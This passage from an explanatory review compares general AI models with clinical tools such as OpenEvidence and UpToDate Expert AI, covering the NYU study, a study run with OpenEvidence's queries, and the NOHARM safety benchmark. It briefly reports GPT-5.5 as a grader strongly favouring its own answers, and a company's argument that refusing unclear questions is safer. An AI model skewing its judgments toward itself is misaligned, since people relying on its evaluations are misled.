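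The score on the risk management section is the closest of these results to a measure of safety, and it improved by only 1.4 points. Even a large improvement on an exam would not show that FitOne warns users about risks. It would be more useful to ask FitOne and Qwen3 for exercise plans, count the missing details as Zaleski and colleagues did, and have experts judge separately whether each plan could hurt the person who asked for it.

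## AI tools for clinicians compared with general models

Two studies published in June 2026 compared general models with OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors. Physicians rated the general models' answers higher in one study but preferred OpenEvidence's in the other. Both studies used clinicians' questions, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?", so they are only indirect evidence about advice to the public on problems such as back pain. But they test finished medical products that hundreds of thousands of doctors use, while most tests of specialised models involve research prototypes.

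### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

OpenEvidence searches medical literature and writes an answer with citations. It is free for individual doctors because advertisers pay for it (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, STAT News). UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health, which also owns UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult. Neither company discloses which model its tool is built on or how it was trained (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*), so either tool could be a general model with additions.

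In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), OpenEvidence did much better than general chatbots. Reviewers found 24% of its answers both relevant and based on evidence, compared with 10% for ChatGPT and Claude and 2% for Gemini. They rated 30% of its answers actionable, compared with at most 4% for any general chatbot. ChatGPT failed to answer 42% of the questions. General models have improved a great deal since then, and many now search the web, so these results don't show which kind of system is better today.

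### The NYU study

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) tested both clinical tools against three frontier models. The study, led from NYU Langone Health and published in Nature Medicine, used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 questions from HealthBench and 100 real queries from clinicians.

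| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude answered three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench is much wider, but OpenAI developed that benchmark, and the three general models in the table also graded the answers by majority vote.

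The 100 real queries are better evidence. They were unpublished queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and three of them graded each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians. All 12 ranked the general models above the two clinical tools. The AI summaries in Google searches scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

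OpenEvidence's main weakness was clarity, on which it averaged 2.84. If its overall score is the simple mean of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three:

(4 × 3.24 − 2.84) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.37

That score is still below the general models' overall scores, but much closer to them. A badly organised answer may only slow down a doctor who can find the relevant sentence in it.

The physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented facts. Neither kind of flag was significantly more common for one system than another, though 100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference in how often rare dangers occur.

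Physicians disagreed considerably about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of their grades were within one point of each other. Most grades were probably 3 or 4, which tends to lower alpha. Averaging over 100 questions cancels out much of this disagreement, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the grade of any one answer.

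UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. The scoring of these refusals could matter a great deal. If each refusal received a 1 for everything, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged:

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 3.68

That would make the answers it did give as good as those of the general models. If the average excluded refusals, its answers were weaker. The effect of a refusal also depends on the user. A doctor can look elsewhere, and may be safer doing so than relying on a guess.

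### What the low grades were for

Physicians could add notes explaining their grades. In response to a reviewer, the researchers sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers into categories. A note could belong to more than one:

| System | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
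| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Google's AI summaries | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

For every system, the notes mention missing content more often than factual errors. OpenEvidence had more notes about safety-critical omissions than the three general models combined, while UpToDate had about as many as each general model. The two clinical tools therefore seem to have different weaknesses. But the notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so the counts are not error rates.

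### Peer review and the companies' objections

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, used only the two public benchmarks and older general models. An anonymous reviewer for the journal objected that HealthBench, its only grader and one of the leading models tested all came from OpenAI. The general models might also have seen the questions during training. The published *Peer Review File* shows that the researchers responded by adding the 100 real queries and the panel of three graders. They later agreed to treat the physicians' review as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

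The same reviewer objected that the researchers had reached the general models through a programming interface but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand. A website can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public programming interface. They also rejected a suggestion to match the answers' length and format, because doctors see those differences in practice. That is a good reason when comparing products, but leaving the differences in makes the study less informative about the value of specialist sources.

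Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, argued that the general models had an unfair advantage because their training data contained the test questions. The company also said HealthBench gave points for style, citing a case where it lost 20% for omitting a particular email header.

These objections are reasonable for the two public benchmarks, but training on published questions can't explain the result on 100 unpublished ones. OpenEvidence has also used exam scores in its own favour. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that it had earlier announced a perfect score on the United States medical licensing exam.

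OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. According to TechTarget, the researchers suggest that hospitals develop their own models, so they may well have an interest in the result. The blinded review limits how much such an interest could have affected the grades, but it doesn't limit the effect on the choice of questions. Outsiders can't check that choice because the team published only sample questions.

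Wolters Kluwer also objected to the small, unpublished set of questions. According to Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, the company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, said the study confused clinical quality with answers that sound complete, and that refusing unclear or risky questions may be safer. He pointed to the company's own test on more than 1,600 clinical queries, according to Darwin Research. A company's test of its own product can't settle the dispute, but Bonis is right that a completeness score may reward answering a question that needed clarifying first.

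### The study of OpenEvidence queries

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues published the results less than two weeks later in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of which were newer than the general models in the NYU study.

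A total of 149 physicians compared answers in pairs without knowing which systems had written them. Each physician received questions from their own specialty and judged which answer was better, and by how much, on five qualities. The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

A system that physicians always preferred would score 100%, and one that they never preferred, without any ties, would score −100%. These are the results when physicians saw the text of the answers without citations:

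| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |
| Source quality | 38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% |

The win difference compares physicians' ratings of the answers, so a difference of 25% doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was accurate 25% more often. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%. Most preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7% to 9.6%.

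Length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system scored better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence had a positive win difference on all five qualities even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

The physicians probably didn't check many facts, since they took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate five qualities. In the main analysis they rated the quality of sources without seeing the citations, so they could judge only from sources named in the text and from how authoritative it seemed. When a separate group of 49 physicians did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead grew on every quality, from 24.7% to 35.7% for accuracy and from 26.2% to 59.7% for verifiability. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they may also make it look more accurate to someone who doesn't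 open them, and they could have helped physicians recognise OpenEvidence.

### OpenEvidence's part in the study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company, and Jean Feng, who led the study, analysed the results without knowing which system was which. These safeguards protect the analysis from bias more than the choice of questions or participants.

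OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 214 (1.8%) responded. About half of those who completed the survey had OpenEvidence accounts. Familiarity seems to have helped the company, since its win difference on accuracy was 33.8% among account holders and 22.6% among other physicians. But it still had a clear lead among physicians without accounts, so account holders alone don't explain the result.

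The researchers published the questions, answers and ratings, which the NYU team didn't do in full. Other groups can therefore have new physicians grade the same answers or check a sample of the claims against guidelines.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the clinicians' queries | NYU Langone's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of queries | 100 | 620 |
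| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to the question's specialty |
| Grading | Each answer from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, by hand | Programming interface |
| Highest overall ratings | General models | OpenEvidence |

The general models' release dates can't explain the disagreement between the studies. Both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on NYU's real queries but did worse than OpenEvidence on Feng and colleagues' set. The newer versions of GPT and Claude in Feng and colleagues' study should also have made the general models stronger. However, OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU team last tested it, and mid-June, the date of the version Feng and colleagues used.

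It probably matters more that each team took its queries from users of one of the kinds of system it compared. People learn what a tool does well and send it those questions. Adam Rodman, a physician in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, each study gave an advantage to the kind of system whose users supplied the queries. OpenEvidence has also adapted its product to the questions its users ask.

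Oermann suggested to Palmer that length was a factor, because NYU's physicians asked short questions and the OpenEvidence queries were far longer. This is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 OpenEvidence queries that Feng and colleagues print, which are all a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". The two sets may differ more in what doctors wanted to know than in length.

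The way researchers collected OpenEvidence's answers could explain its low clarity score in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues used the programming interface to avoid the formatting errors and missing text that can result from copying answers from a website, then displayed all answers in the same format. The NYU study better reflects what a doctor sees on the website if the answers were copied accurately. Otherwise, copying errors may have made some of them appear "disorganised".

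The choice of qualities to grade also affects the results. Two of the five that Feng and colleagues used, source quality and verifiability, suit a tool built around citations. The NYU physicians had no separate scale for sources but did grade clarity, on which fluent general models tend to do well. OpenEvidence also led on accuracy and completeness in the later study, so the choice of qualities can't fully explain the results.

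The grading method can greatly affect results on HealthBench questions. In the NYU study, models graded the answers against rubrics, and OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points below the general models. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence came first, with a win difference of 14.1% on accuracy.

Bias in the model graders may explain part of the difference. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge answers to the OpenEvidence queries, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility. But the models, like the physicians, generally rated OpenEvidence best. The rubrics may therefore explain more of the difference, since they give points for content that a physician comparing two answers might not notice was missing.

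Together, the two studies don't show that either kind of system is better for clinicians in general. The ranking probably depends on what doctors ask and how researchers grade the answers. A fairer test would use questions from a source unconnected with any of the systems.

### How NOHARM counts harm

NOHARM, a medical safety benchmark, meets that condition. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to protect the patients and kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They also wrote 1,000 variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's medical history.

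Each case has a long list of things a doctor might do, such as order a test, start a medicine or arrange a follow-up. There are 4,249 of these actions in total. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Error if the system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaves it out (omission) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No error |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor shouldn't do it | Recommends it (commission) |

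Ratings of 1 and 9 correspond to severe potential harm, 2 and 8 to moderate harm, and 3 and 7 to mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree. A model compares each answer with the list. Its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another's.

In one published example, a doctor asks whether a woman with advanced melanoma can continue an immunotherapy drug after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested continuing more slowly with preventive medicines. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one because restarting the drug as usual could cause a worse reaction.

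The benchmark's main score is a weighted F1, which combines two measures:

precision = points for appropriate actions recommended ÷ points for all recommended actions on the list

recall = points for appropriate actions recommended ÷ points for all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

NOHARM gives an action a weight of 24 if it is linked to severe harm, 8 for moderate harm and 1 for mild harm. In an invented example, a doctor asks about a patient with neck pain and clumsy hands, and four actions are appropriate: an urgent scan of the neck (24 points), advice on when to go to the emergency department (8), a higher screen (1) and a follow-up appointment (1). An answer that recommends everything except the scan has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10/34, or 29%, so its F1 is 45%. An answer that recommends only the scan has a recall of 71% and an F1 of 83%.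 These weights make it harder for useful minor advice to compensate for a dangerous omission than in the HealthBench example described earlier.

### Errors of omission and the ranking of systems

Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors in the July 2026 results. Individual systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was better than no action.

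Wu and colleagues tested four specialised tools that retrieve information from medical sources: OpenEvidence and products from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, these tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the 20 other models. Most of those 20 were general models, but some, such as MedGemma, had medical training. The differences among the four clinical tools could be due to chance.

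The clinical tools also had higher F1 scores than the four best general models as a group. When the researchers added an instruction to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. This narrowed the gap, but the clinical tools stayed ahead as a group. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clinical tools already have carefully written hidden instructions, and that adding more may interfere with them.

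All systems did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details to the cases, but the clinical tools' performance dropped less. This could matter for everyday questions too, since people often mention things unrelated to their symptoms. But NOHARM's cases came from doctors, and the researchers filled in missing information so that specialists could answer them. The test therefore shows little about how these systems would handle an incomplete message from a patient.

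The omission figure probably overstates the danger for doctors. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. A member of the public is less likely to know that a step is missing, such as a blood test two weeks after starting a medicine.

The companies' decisions to take part may also have affected the ranking. Most clinical tools had no public programming interface, so Wu and colleagues first entered 100 cases by hand and gave each company its own results. Four companies later provided access. UpToDate Expert AI isn't in the published comparison, and other companies may have stayed out because they expected to do badly.

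Every tool for which Wu and colleagues had both kinds of result scored lower when questions were entered by hand than when they were sent through the programming interface. The two sets of tests were run at different times, so newer versions of the tools could explain some of the difference. But it adds to the suspicion that the NYU team, which also entered its questions by hand, got worse answers from the clinical tools than those tools can produce.

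Companies could also have trained on the 30% of benchmark cases that the researchers released in June. To see how this would affect scores, Wu and colleagues gave one model the released answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases but not on the secret ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed this pattern.

NOHARM gives the best evidence so far that a specialised product can be safer than a frontier model, at least for doctors' questions to specialists. But the lead may be recent, because one of the NYU study's reviewers said the original version of NOHARM, from December 2025, showed only a very narrow lead for a specialised system. Companies update both kinds of system often, so a ranking can be out of date within months.

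### Doctors who left out good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They could use GPT-5.4 for two cases, any resource for two, and only conventional, non-AI resources for the other two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

The physicians often left GPT-5.4's correct recommendations out of their plans. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and sending more messages wasn't associated with a better plan. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 did. Members of the public in the Oxford trial also failed to use many correct suggestions, so medical training evidently doesn't remove this problem. The physician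 trial scored written plans and didn't measure patient outcomes.

### How retrieval can help or mislead a strong model

NOHARM can't show that retrieval caused the clinical tools' lead, because it compared whole products, whose hidden instructions, base models and search methods all differ. The earlier tests, in which retrieval did little or made answers worse, usually compared the same model with and without retrieval, so their results don't necessarily conflict with NOHARM's. The two June studies can't isolate the effect of retrieval either, because the general models in both could search the web. They compared specialist sources with the open web, along with all the other differences between the products.

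Retrieval helps most when the answer depends on a fact that the model lacks or may have an outdated version of, such as a new guideline or an exact dose. But Oermann told Palmer that clinical tools can pick the wrong references, and he questioned whether good content always improves their answers.

A simple calculation shows why a strong model has more to lose. Suppose the search finds the right passage for a share r of the questions. If the model is correct with probability h when it has the right passage and w when it has a wrong one, then:

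accuracy with retrieval = r × h + (1 − r) × w

With invented numbers, and a search that succeeds 70% of the time, a weak model gains and a strong one loses:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 60% | 92% |
| With the right passage (h) | 90% | 97% |
| With a wrong passage (w) | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 78% | 90% |

The strong model already answers most of the questions correctly without retrieval, so the right passage raises its score by only 5 points, while a wrong one lowers it by 17. Retrieval would therefore help the strong model only if the search succeeded at least 77% of the time, compared with 25% for the weak model. This fits the LiveMedBench result described earlier, in which retrieval helped a small model much more than GPT-5.2.

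A wrong passage can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, because developers often instruct the model to rely on the passages it is given. This instruction is a sensible precaution against invented facts, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat an outdated recommendation or apply advice for most adults to a pregnant woman.

Retrieved passages can also cause omissions even when they are correct. Suppose someone with neck pain asks mainly about their desk and mentions only in passing that they fumble with buttons, a possible sign of pressure on the spinal cord. A similarity search may return five good passages on screens and chairs and none on the spinal cord. A model that relies closely on those passages may leave out the urgent problem, even if it would have recognised the symptom without them.

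Developers can reduce this risk by making the tool search separately for each symptom, or by telling the model to use its own knowledge when the passages don't cover part of the question. They can also tell users how strong the sources are. In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. This can warn a doctor about weak evidence, but a grade based on the cited studies can't show that the search missed a more important one.
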